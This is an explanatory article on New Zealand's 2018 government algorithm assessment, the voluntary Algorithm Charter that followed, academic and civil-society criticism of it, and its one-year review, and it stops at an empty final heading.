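# Reviews and criticism of Liz MacPherson's approach to government algorithms in New Zealand

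## The 2018 algorithm assessment and the Algorithm Charter

New Zealand government agencies use algorithms to approve injury claims, check passport applications, plan school bus routes and estimate how likely offenders are to return to prison. In 2018 Liz MacPherson co-led the first assessment of how agencies use them. She was then head of the statistics agency, Stats NZ, and Government Chief Data Steward, the official who leads on data practice across government. The assessment led to the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, a set of commitments that agencies sign voluntarily. Academics, civil-society groups and a consultancy have since reviewed or criticised this approach. MacPherson left Stats NZ before officials finished the Charter, so only part of what these reviewers and critics examined is her work.

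### Why ministers ordered a stocktake

In May 2018 the government had no central record of the algorithms its agencies used or the decisions those algorithms supported. On 7 May the four ministers responsible for statistics, digital services, justice and social development met to discuss a common approach to digital and data issues. A week later MacPherson and Colin MacDonald, who ran the Department of Internal Affairs and was Government Chief Digital Officer, proposed a stocktake to two of them. They wrote in Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018) that agencies had built data models to suit their own needs. A stocktake, they said, would show which agencies were using algorithms to drive decisions and "provide confidence" that they were following best practice.

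Clare Curran, the digital services minister, and James Shaw, the statistics minister, announced the project on 23 May. The New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018) cited no particular failure. Shaw said that computer models already helped with organ donation and road safety, and that he wanted New Zealanders to be confident that agencies were using their data appropriately. Curran pointed to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was to take effect that Friday, and to New Zealand's rewrite of its own privacy legislation.

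### What the assessment covered and found

In June and July 2018 officials asked 14 agencies a standard series of questions. The agencies included the police, the Department of Corrections, Inland Revenue, Customs and the ministries of health, education and social development. Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018), published that October, summarises what the agencies reported about themselves. Officials compared the answers with six principles for the safe use of data that the Government Chief Data Steward and the Privacy Commissioner had recently issued. They left a more detailed review of the algorithms to a possible second phase.

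Stats NZ sorted algorithms into three categories and focused on one of them, operational algorithms. It defined these as analytical processes that interpret or evaluate information, often from large or complex data sets, and that produce or materially inform "decisions that impact significantly on individuals or groups". These algorithms can use personal information, alone or with other information.

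The other two categories fell outside the main inquiry. Tools for policy development and research, such as those that forecast costs or find trends, have no direct or significant effect on particular people, and agencies described them only in general terms. Business rules are simple rules that people write to constrain or define an activity, and they settle a case "without a significant element of discretion", as when a payroll system works out weekly pay from hours and pay rates. Agencies gave examples of their business rules but no full list.

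Stats NZ listed 33 operational algorithms in an appendix, including one that the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state injury insurer, had yet to introduce. The insurer uses algorithms to approve simple claims automatically, and the Ministry of Education uses them to work out which children qualify for school transport and which routes the buses should take. Corrections calculates the probability that an offender will be reconvicted and re-imprisoned within five years. Police officers at a family violence call can see whether the aggressor is rated a low, medium or high risk of reoffending within two years. Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry, reported no operational algorithms.

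Agencies reported that people still made almost all the significant decisions. Where agencies had automated a decision, it usually went in the person's favour. The two exceptions were Inland Revenue's power to automatically take money from someone's bank account or wages to meet obligations such as child support, and a bill before Parliament that would let court systems issue similar deduction notices for fines. Legislation covered both cases, and the person affected could ask for a review. Stats NZ favoured keeping a human in the loop to review or make decisions informed by algorithms, partly because the public is used to that kind of accountability. It did not argue that people necessarily decide better than computers.

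Checks were weaker once an algorithm was in use. Every agency had some assurance process for developing or buying algorithms, but most had no formal process for reviewing them both during development and afterwards. Public explanations of algorithms were often technical and hard to find.

The recommendations came under five headings, and officials worded most of them as matters to consider:

- Human oversight: agencies could adopt formal policies on the balance between automated and human decisions.
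- Development and procurement: they could take in the views of the people an algorithm would affect, and consider privacy, ethics and human rights. They could also embed te ao Māori, the Māori world view, through a partnership based on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.
- Information and transparency: they could explain clearly how algorithms inform significant decisions, and consider publishing more technical material, including computer code.
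- Review and safeguard: they could regularly review the algorithms behind significant decisions for unintended or adverse effects.
- Sharing best practice: they could pool what they had learned, perhaps through a centre of excellence, and seek advice from experts outside government.

On the day of release, MacPherson said in Scoop's *Algorithms improve government policies and services* (2018) that algorithms were helping agencies deliver better services but needed care. "There's plenty of scope to lift our game," she said.

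### The choice of a voluntary charter

Ministers discussed the assessment on 31 October 2018 and asked for a proposal in response. Stats NZ's *Responding to the Algorithm Assessment report* (2019) gave Shaw four options the following June. Agencies could each respond in their own way, as they were already free to do; ministers could require departments to carry out an action plan; agencies could sign a voluntary charter; or the government could build up the professional and ethical skills of its data analysts. Officials scored each option from 0 to 3 on four criteria.

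| Option | Fit with the assessment's recommendations | Immediate resource implications | Fit with data system priorities | Foundational to the data system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandated action plan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Voluntary charter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Capacity building | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

They recommended the charter together with the skills programme, although the mandated plan had scored two points higher than the charter. That gap came entirely from the resources column, where a high number evidently meant a heavy demand on agencies (the status quo, which needed nothing extra, scored 0). The mandated plan therefore gained points for requiring more resources, so the gap means less than it seems to.

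Officials found "limited appetite" among agencies for the mandated plan, which would also have needed Cabinet's agreement. The charter, by contrast, had broad support, existing staff could deliver it, and it left open the option of more detailed plans later. Officials warned the minister that people might consider the charter too low in impact, that progress would be difficult to monitor, and that agencies might implement it to varying extents.

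They also decided against an independent regulator "at this time", though a report from the New Zealand Law Foundation and Otago University had called for one a month earlier. Stats NZ supported the idea in principle but wanted experience and evidence with which to design regulation. Ministers endorsed the advice in June 2019. According to Stats NZ's *Developing the Charter*, they also agreed that the work could eventually lead to regulation of public and private sector algorithms.

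Officials then consulted 28 agencies on a first draft, and 17 replied in writing. Some were ready to sign. Others liked the purpose but worried about scope and accountability, and a few would not sign the text as it stood. Much of the feedback was that a charter did too little, though other agencies had thought the mandated plan went too far. Stats NZ kept the charter as a public document signed by chief executives, and deliberately let each agency decide how to carry it out. It modelled the charter on the government's Accessibility Charter, under which agencies report progress every six months.

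Shaw opened a ten-point draft to public consultation on 17 October 2019. It applied to operational algorithms and other advanced analytics behind decisions with significant effects on people. Signatories would:

1. explain how algorithms inform significant decisions, or say why they could not;
2. embed a te ao Māori perspective in development or procurement;
3. take into account the perspectives of communities such as LGBTQI+ people, Pasifika and people with disabilities;
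4. consult groups with an interest in an algorithm's development;
5. publish information about how they collect and store data;
6. offer technical information on request;
7. build privacy, ethics and human rights into development and procurement;
8. regularly review how algorithms work in practice, including for bias;
9. have a robust approach to peer-reviewing the findings;
10. explain who is responsible for automated decisions and how to challenge them through a human.

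### MacPherson's departure

MacPherson had by then announced her resignation, on 13 August 2019, after an independent review of the 2018 census. Low participation in the census had delayed its results. Howard (2019) reported in *Government statistician falls on sword after census review* that she would stay until the end of the year. Kelvin Watson, a deputy chief executive, then ran the agency until a permanent successor arrived, according to the State Services Commission's *Appointment of Government Statistician and Chief Executive* (2019).

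MacPherson's successor, Mark Sowden, became both Government Statistician and Government Chief Data Steward on 21 January 2020. The assessment, the advice to prefer a voluntary charter and the ten-point draft therefore date from MacPherson's time in office. Officials settled the final text under Sowden, including the risk matrix and the decision not to include a technical definition. According to Stats NZ's *New Government Statistician Mark Sowden starts today* (2020), Sowden had designed, established and run the data steward function as a deputy chief executive between February 2017 and June 2019.

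### From ten points to a risk matrix

The consultation closed on 31 December 2019 with 34 submissions, most of them in favour of a charter. Many submitters saw no reason to confine it to operational algorithms. Officials therefore proposed in Stats NZ's briefing of 13 February, *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), that the charter cover every new algorithm from the date of signature and every existing one after five years.

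Some agencies that rely heavily on data called this unworkable and said they would not sign. Two weeks later, in Stats NZ's *Developing the Charter* (2020), officials explained the difference in workload to Shaw. A charter for operational algorithms alone would cover between one and six per agency. They had no count for the wider scope but expected it to be much larger. Agencies broadly supported a compromise that would start with operational algorithms and, after two years, extend the commitments to everything except business rules.

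The February briefing also gives the fullest official case for keeping the charter voluntary. Some agencies already had guidance and oversight for their algorithms, and others had none. Stats NZ argued that a voluntary charter would set clear expectations for agencies that wanted them without being "overly prescriptive" to those with well-developed methods. Some submitters had asked who would enforce it, and ten suggested a body to advise on or oversee it. Officials replied that New Zealand's public service is devolved, so each chief executive already answers for their agency's decisions, including those involving algorithms. They added that the Ombudsman and the Privacy Commissioner can investigate complaints. On this view, signing made an existing responsibility explicit, and no new organisation was needed.

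Work stopped during the Covid-19 lockdown. Officials returned in July with a final version that no longer defined its scope by type of algorithm. Craig Jones, a deputy chief executive at Stats NZ, explained why in the agency's *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020). Submitters feared that an artificial category such as "operational algorithms" would suggest that agencies were not applying good practice to the rest of their data work. Many agencies feared that a broad scope would be expensive and stifle innovation. Jones wrote that a risk matrix balanced these concerns.

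### The Charter as launched

Shaw launched the Charter in late July 2020, and the New Zealand Government named 21 signatories. The number had reached 27 by October 2021, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Review of Government Use of Algorithms*. The text in the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) has six commitments:

- Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions. This may include plain-English documentation and information about the data and processes, unless the law restricts it.
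- Partnership: build a te ao Māori perspective into the way the agency develops and uses algorithms, in keeping with the principles of the Treaty.
- People: identify and engage with those who have an interest in algorithms, and consult those whom their use affects.
- Data: understand the data's limitations, and identify and manage bias.
- Privacy, ethics and human rights: regularly peer-review algorithms for unintended consequences and act on the results.
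- Human oversight: nominate a contact for public inquiries, provide a way to challenge or appeal decisions, and explain the role that humans play in them.

The final charter omits the communities named in the draft and the draft's five-year timetable, and it adds a public contact point. The government expressly left Māori data sovereignty for separate consideration. This is the claim that Māori should govern data about Māori people, lands and culture.

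Signatories promise to assess the impact of all the decisions their algorithms inform. Each signatory rates the risk of its own algorithms using a matrix, and the rating determines how firmly the six commitments apply. The matrix combines two ratings, the likelihood of an unintended adverse outcome during standard operations and the impact. Likelihood is improbable (unlikely but possible), occasional (likely at some time) or probable (likely to happen often). Impact is low, moderate or high, depending on how many people the decisions reach, how severe the effects are, or both. A signatory "could" apply the Charter at low risk and "should" at moderate risk, but "must" apply it only at high risk.

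The Charter also gives a more principled reason for having no technical definition. The New Zealand Government says that risks and benefits have little to do with the type of algorithm, and that a very simple one can do as much harm as the most complex, depending on what an agency uses it for and on whom. The matrix was also meant to let agencies leave out most of their everyday business rules, since applying the Charter to all of them would be impossible.

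A small number of agencies still wanted the terms in the matrix defined. Jones responded that the Charter was a public commitment to good practice and "not designed to be a technical document", though his staff were preparing worked examples. He also expected some civil-society groups to object to agencies rating their own risks. He told the minister that, in his experience, agencies had the public's interests in mind and knew most about the possible harms. Stats NZ nonetheless provided for a review after one year, in which the Government Chief Data Steward would assess how well self-assessment was working.

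## The Law Foundation project's criticism and its case for a regulator

Researchers at the University of Otago argued for independent checks on government agencies' algorithms more than a year before the Charter left agencies to rate their own. They were the legal scholar Colin Gavaghan, the computer scientist Alistair Knott, the philosopher John Zerilli, Joy Liddicoat, and James Maclaurin, who co-directed the university's Centre for AI and Public Policy. The New Zealand Law Foundation funded their work, the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project, with a grant of $432,217.

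The Law Foundation project published three texts. The University of Otago (2018) released the project's first reactions on 26 October 2018, the day after the assessment came out. *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, by Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues, discussed the legal questions in the *New Zealand Law Journal* in February 2019. That May, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019) made the full case for a regulator. All three predate the Charter, so their criticism applies to the assessment and to self-regulation by agencies in general.

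### A list and an audit

The researchers welcomed the assessment as a first step. Liddicoat and colleagues strongly supported its proposals for a centre of excellence, for more attention to the views of Māori and other affected people, and for impact assessments before agencies adopt an algorithm. However, Maclaurin said "a list is very different from an audit". The assessment recorded which algorithms agencies used and what for, but contained almost nothing on how accurate the algorithms were, what sorts of errors they made, or whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups than others.

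Knott wanted the proposed centre to ask the same four questions about every system: how accurate its decisions are, whether there is evidence of bias against particular social groups, whether it can explain its decisions, and whether the staff who rely on it have been trained to use it. An agency can describe a tool at length without answering any of these. Liddicoat and colleagues cited a risk tool that the juvenile justice system in Washington DC had used since 2004. When defence lawyers challenged it in 2018, they found two studies of its efficacy, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis, and neither showed that the tool worked.

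A single accuracy figure would not have been enough either. A tool that predicts reoffending can produce false positives, where it flags someone who does not reoffend, and false negatives, where it misses someone who does. Suppose an agency tries such a tool on two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 400 | 80 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend (false positives) | 100 | 20 |
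| Not flagged, but reoffended (false negatives) | 100 | 120 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 400 | 780 |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 86% |
| False positives among people who did not reoffend | 20% | 2.5% |
| False negatives among people who reoffended | 20% | 60% |

The tool is right about 1,660 of the 2,000 people, or 83%. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, it flags one in five from group A and only one in 40 from group B.

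Gavaghan and colleagues described a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a commercial tool that informs sentencing and other decisions in American criminal justice. Among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 42% of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 22% of white defendants. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot be fair in both senses. Someone has to decide which sense matters more for a given use, and the assessment contained no figures to inform that choice.

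An algorithm can be biased even if ethnicity is left out of its data. Corrections' tool for predicting reconviction and imprisonment, RoC*RoI, originally used ethnicity as a variable. After a re-examination in 2003, the department set its effect to zero and kept the tool's accuracy by recalibrating other variables, which correlated closely with ethnicity. This suggests that the remaining variables carry much of the same information. If past policing or sentencing treated Māori unfairly, a score based on a person's criminal record can reflect that unfairness.

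The researchers also questioned one of the assessment's main reassurances, that automated decisions usually go in the person's favour. An inaccurate tool for granting help will miss many people who need it. An agency can make the tool more generous, but Gavaghan and colleagues pointed out that this may cost too much if accuracy is low.

### When a human in the loop helps

Stats NZ had emphasised human oversight. Zerilli asked whether this would mean vetting an algorithm's design, monitoring it in use, or assessing every decision it informed.

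Gavaghan and colleagues drew on decades of research into how people supervise machines. As a system becomes more reliable, its operator finds less to correct, begins to assume it is infallible and stops checking, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a related problem, automation bias, operators trust a system so much that they ignore other information, including what they can see for themselves. Both problems affect experts as much as novices, and training does little to prevent them. Requiring a person to sign off each decision could therefore become what the researchers called a regulatory placebo, which reassures the public without making anyone safer. Human intervention can also make decisions less accurate if the algorithm is better than the person at the task.

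Much of this evidence comes from aviation, shipping and driving, and it may not carry over fully to a government office. Liddicoat and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest in settings like a driverless car, where a supervisor must stay alert with little to do. A caseworker usually has time to read the file. The closest example in the 2019 report is a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose developers had first intended it for New Zealand. The writer Virginia Eubanks found that caseworkers there were tempted to adjust their estimates of risk to match the software's.

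The researchers still saw a role for people when a tool is too unreliable to run alone, when it lacks relevant facts, or when a decision calls for discretion. New Zealand's Court of Appeal gave an example of missing facts in a 2007 case about supervising an offender after release. If an accident had left him tetraplegic, a statistical prediction based on his record would no longer have been a sensible guide to his behaviour.

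Gavaghan and colleagues suggested that officials might make their own judgement before they look at the algorithm's, though they wanted more research on whether this works. They also saw merit in dividing the work between the algorithm and staff, as the Accident Compensation Corporation does. Its system approves simple injury claims and refers the rest to staff, so nobody has to monitor the simple approvals.

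An official who rubber-stamps an algorithm's recommendation may also be unlawfully handing over their power to decide. When Parliament gives an official discretion over a decision, the official generally has to exercise it personally.

### The right to reasons

Liddicoat and colleagues observed that the assessment "barely refers to law at all", although New Zealanders already had rights that applied to algorithmic decisions, including rights to privacy and freedom from discrimination. None of the assessment's recommendations would have created a legal protection or strengthened an existing one.

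Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 gives anyone subject to a decision or recommendation by a government department or minister the right to written reasons on request. The reasons must include the findings on material questions of fact and, with a few exceptions, refer to the information behind those findings. In a 2003 case, *Re Vixen Digital Limited*, the High Court held that where legislation requires reasons, they must allow a reviewing body to understand how the decision-maker reached the conclusion, and people with an interest in the decision to understand its basis.

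No court had yet applied section 23 to an algorithm, but Liddicoat and colleagues found it hard to see why it should not apply. They read it as requiring an explanation that meant something to the person who asked. Publishing computer code, as the assessment had suggested, can help experts check a system, but it does not explain why the agency turned down a particular applicant.

For complex models, Gavaghan and colleagues recommended an additional explanation system, typically a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first and show which factors mattered most in a given case. How best to build one was still an open research question. They did not think machines should have to meet a higher standard of explanation than people, since a judge who gives reasons does not describe what went on in her brain. They also wanted agencies to build algorithms in-house or buy them on terms that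 allowed public inspection. COMPAS's owner had kept its workings secret, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court had rejected a defendant's argument that this was unfair.

### Which algorithms to regulate

Any new rules would need a clear target, and Gavaghan and colleagues drew on the legal scholar Roger Brownsword to explain why that is difficult. A rule that describes a technology precisely is more likely to become outdated as the technology changes, while a loosely worded rule lasts longer but gives the people who must follow it little guidance. The term "artificial intelligence" did not provide a clear target because it has no agreed definition. The researchers also wanted a tighter category than the assessment's "operational algorithms".

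They chose predictive models, which they define as models that estimate an unknown outcome from known information and that developers train on a set of past cases. The outcome does not have to be in the future. For example, a model might estimate whether a tax return already filed is fraudulent. The definition covers old statistical methods as well as modern neural networks. This is useful for a regulator, who can ask the same questions about all these methods, such as how well the model performs on new cases and whether its users rely on it too passively.

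But it leaves out some tools that can do serious harm. One example in the report is the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool, a checkbox form that police have used since 2007. An officer ticks answers about a young person's offending, friends and family, and adds up the points. Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using the score to help select young offenders for boot camps. Critics objected that many of the questions were proxies for ethnicity, so the camps would probably hold disproportionate numbers of Māori. They also objected that young people would suffer for the behaviour of those around them.

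The form falls outside the definition because people devised it by hand, without training it on data. Excluding it is awkward because its score is a prediction in the ordinary sense, and an outside review found in 2010 that the factors it measures are reliable indicators of reoffending. Systems that rank patients for surgery are also excluded, although the researchers accepted that these make very important decisions about individuals. Business rules are excluded too, so a fixed rule that wrongly cut off a benefit would go unregulated however many people it hurt.

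Gavaghan and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that rules aimed at a type of technology would probably not cover the police form at all, and that regulation should sometimes depend on a tool's use and potential harm. They also warned of perverse incentives if rules covered automated tools but not manual ones. Their definition helps decide which systems should undergo standard tests of a trained model, but it is too narrow to set the limits of protection against unfair decisions. Officials later avoided the problem by giving the Charter no technical definition, but this left agencies to work out what it covered.

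### The argument for an independent regulator

The researchers argued for a regulator because New Zealanders' existing rights protect people only if someone enforces those rights. They gave three reasons why the people affected often cannot do so themselves.

1. They may not know that an algorithm played any part in the decision.
2. If they do know, they may lack the time, money or expertise to challenge it.
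3. Even a successful challenge reveals only what happened in one case. To find out whether a system treats one group worse than another, someone has to compare its results across the population.

Gavaghan and colleagues then considered who else might do the job. Courts can rule only on cases brought to them, and a small country produces few test cases. Parliament is slow to respond to new technology. The Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission each cover part of the subject, but an agency would have to deal with them separately, and it was not clear that either had the expertise to test an algorithm for accuracy or bias. The researchers concluded that the case for a specialist body was strong.

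Under the project's proposal, an agency that wanted a new predictive model, or a new use for an old one, would first assess it internally. The Ministry of Social Development already had a detailed questionnaire on privacy, human rights and ethics that could serve as a starting point. The agency would then send the regulator a report on the model, including an accuracy rating. If the regulator saw no new risks, or thought the agency was managing them, the agency could go ahead. Otherwise the regulator could demand more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission.

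After approval, agencies would report on their models every year or every three years. The regulator would keep an algorithm register, issue guidance and publish an annual report listing each model's inputs and outputs, except where disclosure would help people game the model.

The three reasons make a strong case for a body that can obtain data from agencies and compare results across groups, but they do not show that it also needs the power to block a project. To justify that power, the researchers relied on the seriousness of some decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner or remove a child from a family, and on a comparison with medicines and hazardous substances, which need approval before sale.

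The researchers acknowledged that they had no detailed design for the regulator and that few countries had one to learn from. They also acknowledged that a regulator would be less accountable to the public than Parliament, might duplicate the work of existing bodies, and would need the means to enforce its decisions. The government could give the job to an existing organisation rather than a new one. Nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed the results of its questionnaire. The researchers also stressed that they had not surveyed Māori views, and called for consultation with the people most likely to be affected by algorithms.

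### Reactions and the government's course

Outside academics were broadly supportive in the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, thought that without robust regulation and better technical literacy in the public service, algorithms could reinforce inequality and systemic racism. Benjamin Liu, who teaches commercial law at the University of Auckland, emphasised the benefits more and wanted new rules "when the need arises".

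David Parry, head of computer science at Auckland University of Technology, thought the report understated the risks. He thought nobody could properly assess these systems just by inspecting them and checking that they followed a set of rules. He wanted open trials and a regulator like a medicines agency, which would require independent studies showing that an algorithm worked, monitor the outcomes and be able to stop its use. These requirements would be tougher than the Otago procedure, in which the government agency supplies its own accuracy rating.

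In June 2019 officials rejected an independent regulator for the time being, and on 30 July MacPherson convened a Data Ethics Advisory Group instead. Stats NZ (2019) presented the group as a response to the assessment and acknowledged that until then there had been "limited ways to provide assurance" that agencies were using these tools appropriately. Juliet Gerrard, the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, chaired the group, which was to meet four times a year. Its members included specialists in law, health research and research ethics, as well as the chief executive of Women's Refuge. A representative of a Māori data governance group was to join them.

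The group brought in outside opinion, which the Otago researchers had wanted. But Stats NZ described the group's role as advisory and mentioned no power to demand information, inspect an algorithm or stop its use. Four meetings a year would also have left little time to monitor the algorithms listed in the assessment.

data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter* (2020) lists the Otago report among the Charter's foundations. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards* reported in August 2020 that Gavaghan found "plenty to like" in the Charter. He hoped other governments might use it as a blueprint, but said its value would depend on implementation. He still wanted an oversight body covering the whole of government, an idea the one-year review raised again.

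## What the one-year review found about vague scope and voluntary commitments

Critics made two main objections to the Charter, both dating from the public consultation on the draft in late 2019. They argued that agencies would largely decide for themselves which algorithms their promises covered, and that agencies would keep those promises unevenly because they were unenforceable. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter's first year for Stats NZ in 2021. It gathered evidence relevant to both objections, but its terms of reference prevented it from testing either directly.

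### The objections to the draft

The draft covered only operational algorithms and similar tools, and each agency would judge which of its own tools qualified. If an agency left a tool out, the commitments would not apply to it, and without a public list nobody outside the agency would know. In its February 2020 briefing, Stats NZ reported that nine submitters wanted a wider scope and three supported the limit. Others warned that operational algorithms and business rules were too similar to separate clearly. Transparency International New Zealand, an anti-corruption group, asked for clear definitions and a central register.

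The final text dropped the category of operational algorithms, which satisfied people who had found that category too narrow. But the change also gave agencies more discretion, since a signatory now decides whether a process is an algorithm before rating its risk.

The statistician Thomas Lumley made the argument about enforcement in Notstatschat's *Computer says no* in December 2019. He liked the draft charter's principles but doubted that agencies would follow them uniformly, and he drew a comparison with the Official Information Act. The Act requires agencies to decide on a request as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 20 working days. Only the 20-day limit is easy to enforce, because it is hard to prove that a particular delay was unreasonable. Lumley wrote that some people routinely received their answers late on the twentieth day. Agencies that stretch a vague legal duty overseen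 by an Ombudsman are likely to stretch a voluntary one too. He suggested that the Ombudsman or a similar office should be able to rule that an algorithm itself breached the charter, as well as review individual decisions.

Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, rejected the voluntary approach. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* called the wording "weak and vague" and argued that no charter of this kind would protect Māori rights and interests. The network wanted regulation that provided accountability and redress, with Māori involved in governing data at every level. It argued that transparency was not enough, because an agency can fully explain a use of data that the people affected still find unacceptable. It also asked what embedding a te ao Māori perspective meant and how anyone would monitor it.

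Two other groups proposed specific controls. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission Algorithm Charter* called for regular external audits, a public catalogue of algorithms, and a regulator that could compel agencies to cooperate. The council also wanted agencies to publish an impact assessment before introducing or substantially changing any algorithm. It accepted that these measures would add cost and delay. InternetNZ, the non-profit that runs the .nz domain registry, wanted stricter rules only where the stakes were highest. Its *Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) recommended that agencies using operational algorithms be required to accept the charter, undergo independent review and publish information in a shared place online.

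Officials addressed some of these points in the final Charter. Lumley had noticed that an agency could meet the draft's last commitment, to explain what methods of appeal existed, by saying there were none. The final Charter requires a channel for challenging or appealing decisions. It also refers to the Treaty of Waitangi and expressly commits signatories to consult the people an algorithm affects, whereas the draft had promised consultation with groups that had an interest in the algorithm's development.

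The final Charter does not provide for external audits, independent oversight or penalties, and it leaves Māori data sovereignty for separate consideration. It also omits a suggestion officials made in February 2020 that the Government Chief Data Steward publish a quarterly list of signatories' new algorithms.

### How the review worked

Dan Stoner and Callum Sleigh of Taylor Fry interviewed ten outside experts, including Gavaghan, and 14 agencies chosen because they were the most likely to have high-risk algorithms. They also sent questionnaires to other signatories, to agencies that had not signed and to senior managers responsible for analytics, and read governance documents from New Zealand and abroad. Their report, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), is dated 20 December 2021.

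Stats NZ excluded several matters from the review: changes to the Charter's text, its voluntary nature, its extension to the private sector, and any evaluation of outcomes or value for money. It considered the Charter too new to evaluate its outcomes. The reviewers could therefore ask whether agencies found the scope confusing and record opinions about enforcement, but they could not redraft the scope, or assess whether compulsory rules would work better or whether people were getting fairer decisions.

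Most of the evidence also comes from what agencies said about themselves, since the review did not test any algorithms. Taylor Fry had earlier carried out a stocktake of algorithms for the police, one of the agencies, according to Stats NZ's *Official Information Act request* (2022), a reply to a member of the public. The review gives that stocktake as an example of progress.

### What agencies had done in the first year

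Almost all the agencies and experts supported the Charter. Agencies said it helped them manage public perception and gave their data teams a way to raise concerns with senior managers. One expert was more critical because of its vague wording and lack of accountability.

Most signatories had changed something at least partly because of the Charter. They had drawn up lists of their algorithms, rated the risks or set up ethics committees. Some had published their lists, and most of them would not have done so without the Charter. The Ministry of Justice's web page gave each algorithm's purpose, users and risk rating. Some agencies had chosen a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one because people could oversee it more easily. But agencies were also using several other frameworks for handling data, so Taylor Fry could not always tell which one had prompted a change.

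Few agencies had applied the commitments to particular algorithms. Agencies still had to do most of the work of identifying and managing bias, and some had struggled to find anyone who knew how to measure it.

No agency reported that the Charter had stifled innovation, but the reviewers attributed this partly to how little most agencies had implemented. One sophisticated user of algorithms had not signed because it feared it could not afford to comply. The reviewers thought it might have misread parts of the Charter and overestimated the work involved, though they also considered it better placed than most to judge.

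Agencies found the te ao Māori commitment particularly difficult, and many did not know what it required in practice. Te Mana Raraunga had asked the same question about the draft. Most agencies had some way of consulting Māori, such as an internal reference group, but were unsure what to do beyond that. They also kept turning to the same few experts, often without paying them. The reviewers suggested that officials write detailed guidance with Māori data experts and remind agencies to involve Māori from the start of a design.

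Although the commitment to a te ao Māori perspective set Māori data sovereignty aside, the reviewers concluded that agencies could not carry out the commitment without first working out how Māori data sovereignty applied to their data.

In *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) followed up the review's suggestions. Knott had also co-written the Law Foundation project's 2019 report. They reported that Te Kāhui Raraunga, an organisation directed by iwi (tribal) leaders, had written its own framework for governing AI that uses Māori data. It had also called for an urgent overhaul of the Charter to match the framework.

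### Who decides what the Charter covers

Several agencies had trouble deciding what to include. Some had hundreds of processes to check one by one. They were unsure whether to include tools that inform policy or funding, or efficiency tools that do not directly inform decisions. They also disagreed over whether a business rule could be an algorithm, and whether to count rules individually or as a set.

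The risk matrix did not settle these questions. Most agencies found it simplistic, and some used their own tools instead. Some worried that an agency could game the matrix because nobody else checked its rating. When agencies shared case studies, some thought another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm. This shows that agencies could read the same matrix differently, though not that anyone cheated. The matrix also considers only harm to New Zealanders. Andrew Chen, another of the experts Taylor Fry interviewed, pointed out in *The Algorithm Charter* that this leaves out people overseas and the environment.

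The reviewers nonetheless advised against defining "algorithm". They thought a definition might exclude important tools, which they considered worse than some confusion. They recommended more examples of what to include and a more detailed risk tool, perhaps based on Canada's impact assessment, that would require agencies to justify a low rating. Because changes to the text were outside the review's scope, this advice is weak evidence against a definition.

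Whether a rule gets assessed under the Charter can depend on how the agency classifies it. Suppose a welfare agency sends out 50,000 forms a year, and its computer suspends a person's benefit if the form does not come back within ten working days. If one form in 200 goes to an old address, the agency wrongly suspends 250 people's benefits a year. Because the rule involves no discretion, the agency might treat it as one of the everyday business rules that the Charter is meant to leave out, and never rate it.

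If the agency does rate the rule, its staff could reach either end of the matrix:

- **Low risk:** The chance of a mistake with any one form is 0.5%, so staff call it improbable. They restore payments within days and regard the impact as low. The agency "could" apply the Charter.
- **High risk:** The rule wrongly suspends about five people a week, so staff call a mistake probable. Someone who misses a payment may be unable to pay the rent, so they regard the impact as serious. The agency "must" apply the Charter.

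The Charter does not specify whether to count the risk per person or across everyone affected.

Stats NZ replaced the matrix with a new test in December 2023, as part of a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessments. An agency first answers a short set of screening questions about whether the algorithm is likely to automate, replace or inform decisions with a "material impact" on people, and whether it uses sensitive personal information or certain kinds of AI. If the agency answers "yes" or "unsure" to any question, it should complete a full questionnaire and write a report on the risks and controls.

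Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* defines a material impact as one that could reasonably be expected to affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services in a real and potentially harmful way. In the guide's example, an agency that uses software to turn handwriting into text probably does not need a full assessment if it is digitising an archive. It may need one if it is reading application forms for a service, because the software might misread some people's handwriting and hurt their chances.

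The benefit rule is easier to classify under the new test. The guide lists access to social welfare as an example of a material impact, so the agency should carry out the full assessment. Doubtful cases now go to the full assessment too, whereas under the Charter an agency could leave them out.

But the agency still answers the questions itself. Stats NZ does not intend the full process to capture every business rule, and it does not treat highly unlikely impacts as material. Staff could therefore argue that a 0.5% chance of error is too small to matter. Agencies are also free to use only the parts of the toolkit that suit them. The test replaces the risk matrix, but data.govt.nz still displays the matrix on the Charter's page.

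### Enforcement and oversight

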